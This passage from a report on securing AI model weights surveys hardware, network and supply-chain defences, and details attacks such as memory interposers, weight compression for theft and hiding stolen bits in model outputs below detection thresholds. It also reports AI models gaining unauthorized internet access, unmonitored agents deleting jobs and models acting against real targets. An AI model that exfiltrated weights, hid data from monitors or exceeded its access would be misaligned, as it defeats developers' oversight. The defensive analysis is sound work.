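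Whether the attack works also depends on the signature's format. Schneier explains in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that an earlier version works only on signatures without padding, the fixed filler that normally surrounds the hash. DeepMind's version can handle one common type of padding if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes, but a typical firmware hash has only 32. DeepMind expects its method to help there too, but has not tried it at a realistic size.

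The second result is more worrying for old firmware because it concerns factoring, which reveals the private key itself. The attacker needs no access to the supplier, only the public key, which he can often get from any device of the same model. Antipov gives an estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years to break one 1,024-bit key. At one cent per core-hour, that comes to between $44 million and $88 million, too much for RAND's SL4 attacker but well within the $1 billion budget at SL5. DeepMind's method would cut the cost of each further key about 30-fold, after preparation that costs roughly as much as breaking one key. DeepMind has not built the method, so this saving is still theoretical. However, the factoring record is approaching 1,024 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor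 an 896-bit number in September.

An attacker with the private key could sign malicious firmware today that an old device would accept as genuine. An update cannot fix this if the public key is in memory that can't be rewritten. New accelerators probably do not depend on 1,024-bit keys, but older power, cooling and network equipment might. A specification should require operators to list the signature method of every device with firmware, and to replace or isolate any device that still accepts 1,024-bit keys.

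*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. That is now less certain, because on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

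Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the same move immediately. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes the NSA's warning that some equipment agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later. Firmware keys are an obvious example, because a key built permanently into a chip lasts as long as the chip. Caliptra's second version already supports post-quantum signatures, so a company ordering servers now can reasonably ask for them in the contract.

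## Whether AI chips can protect data from someone with physical access

A server that arrives untampered can still be compromised later. Technicians, administrators and the owner of a rented data center all have access to machines that a foreign hacker would have to break into. Confidential computing is designed to keep data secret even from them. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models.

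### How a model gets onto a protected chip

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server with an Nvidia H100 accelerator. The host is the rest of the server, including its main processor (CPU) and the owner's software. The developer does not trust the owner, so it needs a protected area that covers a small part of the host and the whole accelerator. Nvidia publishes only an outline of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in much of the rest by intercepting traffic between the software and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. In simplified form, the process has five steps:

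1. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the owner cannot read. Security processors on the accelerator check that Nvidia signed each piece of firmware before running it.
2. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The accelerator blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control settings.
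3. The accelerator signs a report of its identity, firmware and settings, using a key derived from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip. The virtual machine compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. The CPU produces a report of its own for the developer. A careful developer releases the key to the weights only after both checks.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and puts them in a shared buffer, where the owner can see only encrypted data. The accelerator fetches the data, rejects anything that has changed on the way, and decrypts the rest.
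5. The accelerator computes with the unencrypted weights and encrypts the answers before they leave. When the job ends, it erases the keys and its protected memory.

During the fifth step, the packaging provides most of the protection because the accelerator's memory sits under dense layers of wiring. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who opens the package to probe it is likely to destroy the silicon.

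### What a hostile owner can still learn

Gu and colleagues found that the virtual machine encrypts the contents of its commands to the accelerator but leaves most of the accompanying labels readable. Someone who controls the host, such as the owner, can use these labels to follow what the accelerator is doing, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time a large transfer takes also gives some indication of its size.

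The leaks that researchers confirmed did not include model weights. However, the researchers could not assess the path that ordinary AI programs use to send work to the chip, because Nvidia keeps that software secret. They also tried to read about 4 million positions in the chip's control settings. Roughly 333,000 returned a value with protection off, but only 1,042 did with it on. Nvidia does not document what most of these settings do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 1,042 that stay readable are harmless.

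The owner can also switch the machine off. Confidential computing is not designed to prevent this, but the SL5 draft covers the availability of models as well as their secrecy.

### What the accelerator leaves to the processor beside it

An Nvidia accelerator needs an Intel or AMD processor to create the protected area. The processor isolates the virtual machine, encrypts its memory and provides evidence of what software is running in it. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore access the model without defeating any of the accelerator's own defenses.

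Newer accelerators better protect the links between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), describes a mode for eight Hopper accelerators (the H100's generation) in which data crosses the NVLink connections unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators.

The newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends this to a whole rack, encrypting every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Speed may no longer be much of an obstacle, since Nvidia reports only a small slowdown on Blackwell in its own test with the model Qwen 3.5.

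Nvidia makes the Vera CPU itself, so a buyer no longer depends on a second chipmaker for the CPU. But the CPU is still inside the protected area, and there are many more parts to check. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia said it is a challenge to attest dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, two research groups published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server defeat the CPU's part of the protection. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

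The attacks exploit the fact that the CPU always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An eavesdropper who sees an encrypted value twice knows that the underlying data is the same, and can sometimes work out what it is. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Intel dropped this feature in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

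Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a setup built from secondhand parts for under $1,000. That is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, although inventing the method took far more skill than such an attacker has.

Researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server. With it they could sign a false report for any computer, claiming it was a protected Intel server. They also presented a report from an Nvidia accelerator in another machine as if it came from their own, and ran AI programs that appeared to be protected but were not. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop similar software attacks.

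AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for Intel processors. Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change the encryption in existing chips, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to work for the foreseeable future.

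Thiergart and colleagues write in the SL5 draft that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, but Nvidia's white paper excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Its stated goals include making sure that interposers on memory connections cannot leak data. However, that memory belongs to the CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its encryption to the CPU makers, who exclude interposer attacks. A buyer who reads only Nvidia's document could easily think that someone protects against these attacks.

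### Attacks that work without touching the machine

Some attacks on the same protections need no physical access, so guards would not notice them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, so anyone with the secret could forge reports for that processor. Milan dates from 2021, and the result does not show that AMD's newer processors have the same flaw.

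Researchers have also extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted data, in a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

Less has been published on accelerators. Gu and colleagues cite studies that inferred secrets from a GPU's radio emissions or its use of shared caches, and others that found weak isolation between users of one chip. Most of these attacks require the attacker to already be able to run programs on the same GPU. So does GPUHammer, a 2025 Rowhammer-style attack from the University of Toronto on an Nvidia A6000, which could reduce an image model's accuracy from 80 percent to under 1 percent by flipping one bit. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which catches single flips but slows the chip somewhat. A developer that has an accelerator to itself is much less exposed to these attacks unless an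 intruder gets into its virtual machine.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft requires accelerators in weight enclaves to protect a model even if an attacker controls the host or physically attacks the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want data encrypted at its source and decrypted only inside the accelerator. Before decrypting data, the accelerator must block the host's access to the memory that holds it, and it may restore access only after re-encrypting the data. Today's products meet some of the requirements.

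| The SL5 draft's requirement | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators |
|---|---|
| Run only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Met by signature checks at startup |
| Prove identity and firmware to an outside party | Met for the accelerator, but the CPU needs a separate check |
| Encrypt data on links between accelerators | Met by Blackwell; not met by Hopper's eight-accelerator mode |
| Control access to their own memory, whatever the host does | Blackwell depends on the CPU's protected area |
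| Stop approved operations from leaking data in combination | No mechanism |
| Resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted | Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope |

The fifth requirement is needed because signing operations individually does not stop a hostile host from choosing their order. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might return a result to the host. Both are harmless alone, but the host could run them in an order that sends out the weights.

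Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that leaves the CPU out of the protected area. The accelerator controls its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. With a design like this, protection would no longer depend on the CPU memory that TEE.fail exploits. It would not by itself stop someone from probing the accelerator, and developers that use other companies' chips would have to persuade those companies to adopt it.

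Developers could tackle the combination problem without a chipmaker's help by merging many small operations into a few large programs and verifying that none of those programs leaks data. This takes more engineering. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either approach is practical for training or for research into a model's inner workings, where the operations keep changing.

They also do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A company that wants to reach SL5 in 2028 has little time left to influence a chip's design.

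### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Text would go in and answers would come out through a minimal interface with no command for reading the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, any of which an attacker might exploit in an ordinary server.

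One memory area inside the chip would hold the weights and accept data only once. A second would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that no weights could reach the second area. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations and raise an alarm. Because such a chip would be far simpler than a GPU, engineers might be able to prove that important parts of its design are correct.

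Banks already rely on sealed devices called hardware security modules to guard encryption keys. These devices contain fairly simple circuits, whereas a secure weight module has to hold a powerful accelerator, which gives off far more heat. Its enclosure would have to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A large model would also need several accelerators, so designers would have to build one very large enclosure or protect the links between several small ones.

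Existing standards for tamper resistance are not strict enough either. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, does not explicitly address attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues call for additions such as active intrusion detection, automatic erasure of secrets, and defenses against side-channel attacks. They expect the complete module to take several years.

Someone would also have to hold the keys. In today's products the chipmaker usually does, and a developer or government may not accept that for its most valuable model. Firmware updates also make verification harder, because each update changes the measurements that an outside party checks.

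The hardest problem may be distillation, which even a perfect enclosure would not prevent because it requires only the model's answers. The module could return less detail, add a little noise or flag suspicious patterns of questions, but each of these could make it less useful to honest customers. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-guarding device can safely offer, and nobody has done comparable work for AI models. The module would also run only finished models, so it would not protect weights during training.

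### Whether chips could replace guarded buildings

If chips alone could keep weights secret, developers could protect them without guarded buildings, which are expensive and cannot be put around every customer's server room. Gekker and colleagues point out that confidential computing could let developers run private models on machines they do not own, at a customer's site or in an internet provider's network. Customers could also check a cloud company's protections cryptographically instead of relying on its contract.

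Some blockchain projects relied on chips alone to protect data, letting anyone join with a machine in any location if it produced a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues broke the protections of several of these projects and obtained the master key of Secret, a network with a market value of $57 million. Since then, projects have begun to check that machines are in known data centers, or to accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related remedy, in which an organization vouches for particular machines, and argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

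This is good evidence that today's chips can only supplement guarded buildings, not replace them. The chips' protections are still useful, because guards cannot see an administrator copying data over the network. In confidential mode, Nvidia's accelerators block the management controller from customer data and disable a debugging port that technicians could misuse. The building's security makes interposers much harder to install, because an attacker would have to get one past the escorts and the two-person rule, or hide it in the server before delivery.

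Neither layer stops an attacker who buys a server, extracts its key at home and uses it to sign false reports. A developer that sends weights to any machine with a validly signed report could send them to this attacker. A specification should therefore require operators to record the identity of every CPU and accelerator at installation, and to release weights only to machines on that list. Operators could do this at little cost with current hardware.

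Better chips could reduce the need for physical security, but showing this would take a demanding test. A developer could give skilled attackers the design documents, several production machines holding encrypted dummy weights, and months of unsupervised access. The attackers would succeed if they recovered the weights or got a false report accepted. If several teams with the resources of a state failed, the developer would have a serious argument for relaxing physical security.

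If they succeeded, it would still be useful to know how long they needed at the machine. A chip that takes an hour to compromise would be good enough in a hall that guards can reach within minutes of an alarm, but useless in an unattended one.

Gekker and colleagues want specifications for tests of this kind. They say no commercial service can fully imitate the strongest states, and they think government teams could do better. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests and could gain from such specifications. Their doubts about commercial testing are fairly credible because they go against the company's interests.

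TEE.fail was already a small version of this test for the CPUs in today's servers, and they failed it against equipment that cost about a millionth of an SL5 attacker's budget. The attack bypassed the accelerator without attacking it directly, so the accelerator's own package would be the most informative next target.

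## Whether networks can be closed off without stopping the work

An attacker who cannot get near the hardware can still try the network, which is cheaper than recruiting a technician and carries little risk of arrest. The attacker has to get through several stages before copying a model, and a specification can require a control at each one. These controls are difficult to design because researchers need many of the same connections an attacker would use.

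### From a first foothold to a copied model

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights. Most correspond to a particular stage of an intrusion.

The attacker first needs a foothold, often gained when an employee opens a malicious program on a laptop. Anthropic's employee devices run only approved software, which can block such a program however it arrives. This helps less if the attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program, so the company also has to install security updates quickly.

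The attacker uses the laptop to look for credentials. Anthropic's staff log in with hardware keys tied to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. He may still be able to copy a session token, the digital pass a system issues after a login. To limit what he can do with it, Anthropic requires a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts, and its sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the token is valid.

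The attacker then tries to move from ordinary office systems toward the model weights. Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity, which should stop or delay him. The barriers have to go around the training cluster because there is rarely a place for them inside it. The management network needs stronger separation than the rest.

Finally, the attacker has to copy the weights and get them out. IAPS lists three routes: the main network, the management network and covert channels. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, blocks anyone from writing them to cloud storage outside its perimeter, and limits the rate at which data can leave.

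Anthropic does not aim to stop states with these controls, and outsiders can't judge how complete they are. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six.

### Air gaps and the connections that remain

An air gap prevents attackers from connecting to a network over the internet. But people still have to bring in data and software and take out results, and an attacker can use any of these transfers. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used USB drives to reach computers in Iran's nuclear program that had no internet connection. A data diode can limit a remaining link to one-way traffic, but it does not check what passes through.

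Results deliberately released from a closed network can also carry secrets. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a financial firm that runs an open model on its own machines to keep sensitive data inside. If an attacker has tampered with the model beforehand, it can encode secrets from its prompts in its choice of words. The attacker can then read those secrets in the firm's public documents without connecting to the firm's network.

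Administrators need access to every machine, so their network should have its own switches and cables and no route to the internet. The firmware in management controllers may contain flaws that let an intruder skip the login, so these controllers should accept commands only from this network. Administrators would also need separate workstations without email or web browsing. In December 2024, after Chinese state hackers broke into American telephone companies, CISA and its partners recommended physically separate management networks. A supplier's remote-support line can undo this separation, so an assessor should check for one.

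Sites that share an air-gapped network also need links between them, and the cables run far outside the sites' fences. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors from different manufacturers in series on each link, an approach the NSA calls the "Rule of Two." The first device encrypts the data with its own key, the second encrypts the result with another, and matching devices at the far end remove the layers in reverse order. A spy who taps the cable has to defeat both products.

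The SL5 draft counts two suppliers as different if they are different manufacturers. Two manufacturers can still use the same encryption chip or software library, so an assessor should check for shared parts. Encryption also doesn't stop an intruder on a machine at either end from sending out stolen files, because the encryptors carry them like any other traffic.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

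A cap on outgoing data still works after the other controls have failed. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that because model weights are so large, an operator might be able to limit uploads so tightly that even an attacker who fully controls the servers cannot get the model out, while customers still receive their answers. By May 2025, Anthropic had included outgoing bandwidth controls in its safeguards.

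The time needed to steal a model's weights over a network is the size of the file divided by the speed of the link. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 1 million bits a second needs 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first.

| Outgoing limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
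| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much further because he can repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much data as its original training used. Its accuracy on a standard exam fell by only 1.6 percent.

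The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker because it rests mainly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, not on tests of a recovered model. The ratios also assume that the model starts at 16 bits per parameter. If the terabyte file already uses 8 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter makes it only about seven times smaller, and stealing it at 1 megabit per second takes 13 days instead of 6. A specification writer should still assume that a thief can compress the weights at least this much.

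Time matters because it gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, *p*, of detecting the theft each day:

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^(number of days)

If *p* is 1 percent, a theft that takes 93 days succeeds about 39 percent of the time, and one that takes 6 days about 94 percent. To make the theft of a terabyte last a year, the operator would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 254 kilobits a second if the weights were uncompressed, or 16 kilobits a second if they were compressed 16-fold. The lower limit still allows almost 30 million words a day.

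That would be plenty for a research group's reports but far too little for a public service. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about work by Roy Rinberg and four coauthors, estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. A cap that allows this much traffic would also let a thief send out the weights in about a day. One reader objected that customers would notice if every request failed for 24 hours, so a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only part of the capacity. That's right, but a thief who can finish within a day may not care about being noticed.

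Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and his coauthors used language models to compress chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text, which would let an operator set the cap ten times lower. Asking the model to shorten its own answers reduced mathematics and coding responses to about 3 percent of their original size. In an experimental scheme, a small model outside the barrier asks a large one inside ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. The scheme works for only some problems, so it isn't ready for general use.

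The SL5 draft also lets companies save bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, or releasing only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside carry it out. Thiergart and colleagues say that the bandwidth cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They require hardware to enforce the cap, since an intruder could change a software setting. The cap also has to cover every exit, because a strict limit on the main link is useless if the management network has a fast connection of its own.

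A cap that protects a whole model may not protect an adapter, a small set of extra weights that companies add to specialize a model. An adapter may be only 10 to 200 megabytes, so even at 1 megabit a second, a thief could copy one in 80 seconds to 27 minutes.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who has hijacked a server behind a public AI service can hide stolen data in the model's answers and collect it through ordinary customer accounts, without needing a separate connection. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment and picks one partly at random. When two fragments fit about equally well, the hijacked server can choose the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1, and the answer will still read normally.

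*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking a model's answers on a separate, trusted server. A model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, and those choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the trusted server uses the same model, prompt and seed, it should choose the same fragments. Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it because the server can process a finished text all at once.

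In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for stolen data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The main problem is false alarms. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so honest servers sometimes choose a different fragment. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model. They also tested the earlier classifier as an alarm that goes off at the first fragment it rates as dangerous, and it went off within 250 answers in nearly every honest series.

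Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and gives more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. In tests, it raised no false alarms and always caught a thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could better avoid detection by altering only choices so close that rounding might have changed them anyway. The method caught such a thief hiding 0.026 bits per fragment on one model, but missed one hiding 0.030 bits per fragment on another, even after 250 answers.

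At 0.030 bits per fragment, a thief who controlled every server of a service that produces a trillion fragments a day could leak a terabyte in about 260 days, or about 16 days if he compressed the weights 16-fold. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 fragments, or a few long answers. Detection therefore works best with a cap and a rule that keeps seeds away from the servers that generate the answers, if engineers can find a practical way to separate them. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a coauthor of both detection papers and of the text compression work, so an unconnected team repeating the tests would be useful.

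### Why a cap gets in the way of training at several sites

A cap blocks any transfer as large as a model, but training one model at several sites involves repeated transfers of that size. The sites have to combine their gradients after each step, and a full set of gradients contains one number for every weight.

If each update to a model is one terabyte and a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging a full update after every step would require 400 gigabits a second in each direction. Under a cap of 1 megabit a second, a single exchange would take 93 days.

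Developers can exchange updates less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method let groups of machines train separately for about 500 steps at a time, though on models far smaller than today's. In the example, training this way would still require 800 megabits a second, 800 times the cap. Even one exchange a day would need 93 megabits a second, enough for a thief to take the whole model in a day. The operator can't easily exempt gradients from the cap, because encrypted gradients and encrypted weights look the same from outside.

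The SL5 draft's alternative is to make such transfers between weight enclaves on encrypted disks. Guards can count the disks, two people can sign for each one, and a courier without the key cannot read them. A van that delivers one terabyte a day moves as much data as a 93-megabit-per-second link running continuously, and a full van can carry much more.

If sites exchanged gradients on disks once a day, a 90-day training run would have 90 exchanges instead of nearly 390,000. The draft suggests this only as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from the results. Sites can do much of that practice separately, so it may suit daily exchanges better than the earlier stages of training do. The draft gives no traffic figures or test results. Disks also create risks. A corrupt insider could write weights to a disk meant for gradients, and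 a disk from another site could bring in malicious code.

A company could avoid the problem by training at one site, if it can get enough power there. If it can't, it would have to accept either slower training or a link fast enough for attackers to steal data through. A specification should make the company choose before it builds.

### Intruders that companies have found

The known cases show what intruders have taken and how long they had access. Most of the details come from government statements, news reports and the companies themselves.

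| Intrusion | Time inside or undetected | What the intruders got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Not published | Details of AI designs from an internal discussion forum |
| Microsoft's cloud email, May and June 2023 | At least six weeks in some mailboxes | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone |
| US telephone companies, made public in 2024 | One to two years, by a US official's estimate | Call records, some private communications, data on court-ordered wiretaps |
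| Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI, November 2025 | Not published | Names, email addresses and other account details of OpenAI's business users |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About two weeks of access | Use of the restricted Mythos Preview model |

The New York Times reported the OpenAI breach in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. As IAPS notes, OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it believed the hacker was acting alone.

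Chinese state hackers got into the email accounts with forged login tokens signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered them, with the help of detailed logs it had paid extra for. Another Chinese group carried out the telephone intrusions. A third, Volt Typhoon, kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, according to a 2024 advisory from CISA and its partners. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that US agencies continue to warn that state hackers are using such access to prepare for future attacks.

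The Anthropic case began when contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. It seems to be the same breach that let outsiders use Mythos Preview on the day of its release. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached model weights or customer data.

A bandwidth cap would probably not have stopped any of these intrusions, because emails, call records and forum posts are small. Better control of credentials and suppliers would have helped much more. The cap could still be useful, since the known cases probably leave out most state attacks, but companies should not put off fixing passwords, keys and contractor access while they build it.

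Recent failures at AI companies also cast doubt on how quickly they would notice a theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computers. A contractor had misconfigured a test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the company did not find an incident from January until August. In another case, Anthropic learned that unmonitored AI agents were running on a sensitive cluster only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

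Although these were not foreign intrusions, a company that wrongly believes a test environment is isolated could make the same mistake about a weight enclave. A specification should require someone to test the isolation regularly by trying to get data out. The SL5 draft includes such tests but doesn't specify how often to run them.

### How AI has changed the attacker's pace

The case for tighter specifications is stronger now that AI can do much of a hacker's work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times making several requests a second.

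Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a large and real improvement in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at this, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI was much less sure of an improvement in finding flaws. The number of reported flaws rose sharply after the model's limited release, but spending on the search also rose sharply.

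An intrusion also requires many steps after the first exploit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster estimate.

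Simulations are easier to attack than a well-defended company, but models have also attacked real targets. In July 2026 the institute ran one exercise 122 times with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, models took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Early users of Mythos-class models told Axios that people still had to direct the work and check the results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). A state with experienced hackers can supply those people, so this requirement limits amateurs more than the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

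Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that the danger comes less from new exploits than from greater speed and reach across a whole operation. If so, controls that depend on human reaction time lose the most value. Requiring a new login every hour usefully limits a person who steals a token, but an AI agent can do a great deal in an hour. If an analyst doesn't see an alarm until morning, the response may come too late, so software has to cut off suspicious accounts automatically.

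A physical cap on bandwidth loses much less of its value as hackers improve. A better hacker may reach the weights sooner and compress them more, but still cannot send more than 1 megabit a second through a link capped at that rate. This is a strong reason to specify such limits now, when nobody knows how well AI models will hack in 2028.

### Whether isolation would cost a company its lead

The main objection to an air gap is that the company would fall behind competitors that stay connected. Its researchers could not look up a paper, install a new software package or use an outside cloud service from their usual workstations. If a company were six months ahead of its nearest rival and isolation slowed its progress by 20 percent, its lead would be gone in two and a half years, all else being equal, or in one year if the slowdown were 50 percent.

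Supporters of isolation reply that only the most sensitive work needs it. A company could keep its sales, its older models and most of its public services on ordinary networks, and isolate the models that would be most useful to a foreign state. They add that the theft of a model could erase much of the six-month lead in a day, so it is reasonable to accept some loss of speed to reduce that risk.

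The reply is convincing for the innermost layer but less so for the SL5 draft as a whole. The draft's air gap surrounds the whole research network, not just the weight enclaves. At a company that mainly develops such models, this could cover most of the researchers. Isolation also does not suit a model the company wants to sell, because a public service needs outside connections and a cap high enough for its traffic.

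A company could start by air-gapping the finished weights and training checkpoints of models it has not released. Few people need to copy those files, so a strict limit on copying them should disrupt little work. Extending the air gap to everyday research would make more sense after the company has tried it with one team and measured the delay.

### Measurements that companies could publish

The most useful missing figure is how much data a research team needs to send out of a weight enclave each day. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own cap on outgoing data, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Without traffic figures, nobody can tell whether a team could work within a cap of 100 kilobits a second. A company could measure this traffic now on its existing network.

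Nobody has published a test of aggressive compression on a leading model. A developer could compress its own model's weights, retrain them and report how much ability came back, which would show how low the cap on outgoing data has to be. It could also train a model across two sites that exchange data once a day and compare it with one trained normally.

Companies also publish little about how long intruders stay undetected or how far they could get. After the July incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but the office was still asking which period and models they covered. Companies could produce better figures by hiring testers to break in and reporting how many hours the testers needed for each stage, when the first alarm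 went off, and how much dummy data they got out before someone stopped them.

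## Whether outside software, data and models can be trusted

A facility can cut its internet connection and still depend on outsiders. Developers build training software from open-source libraries that volunteers and other companies maintain, and they need regular updates to them. They train models on huge collections of text and code, most of it written by strangers. They may also use other organizations' models, for example to filter data. The facility has to bring all of this across the air gap, for example on a disk.

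Malicious code can do anything that the account running it is allowed to do. A model file can also hide code, and someone may have trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Training data shapes the model trained on it, even though the data itself doesn't run. Much of the malware in recent cases steals passwords and sends them out, and an air gap would block the sending. In a weight enclave, sabotage is the bigger worry, because code can spoil a training run without an outside connection.

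### How a trusted package turns hostile

Programmers download shared code as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically. In December 2022, an attacker exploited this automatic fetching to target users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training AI models. PyTorch's test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI priority. For about five days, people who installed the test version on Linux also got the malicious package, which collected files and login keys from their computers.

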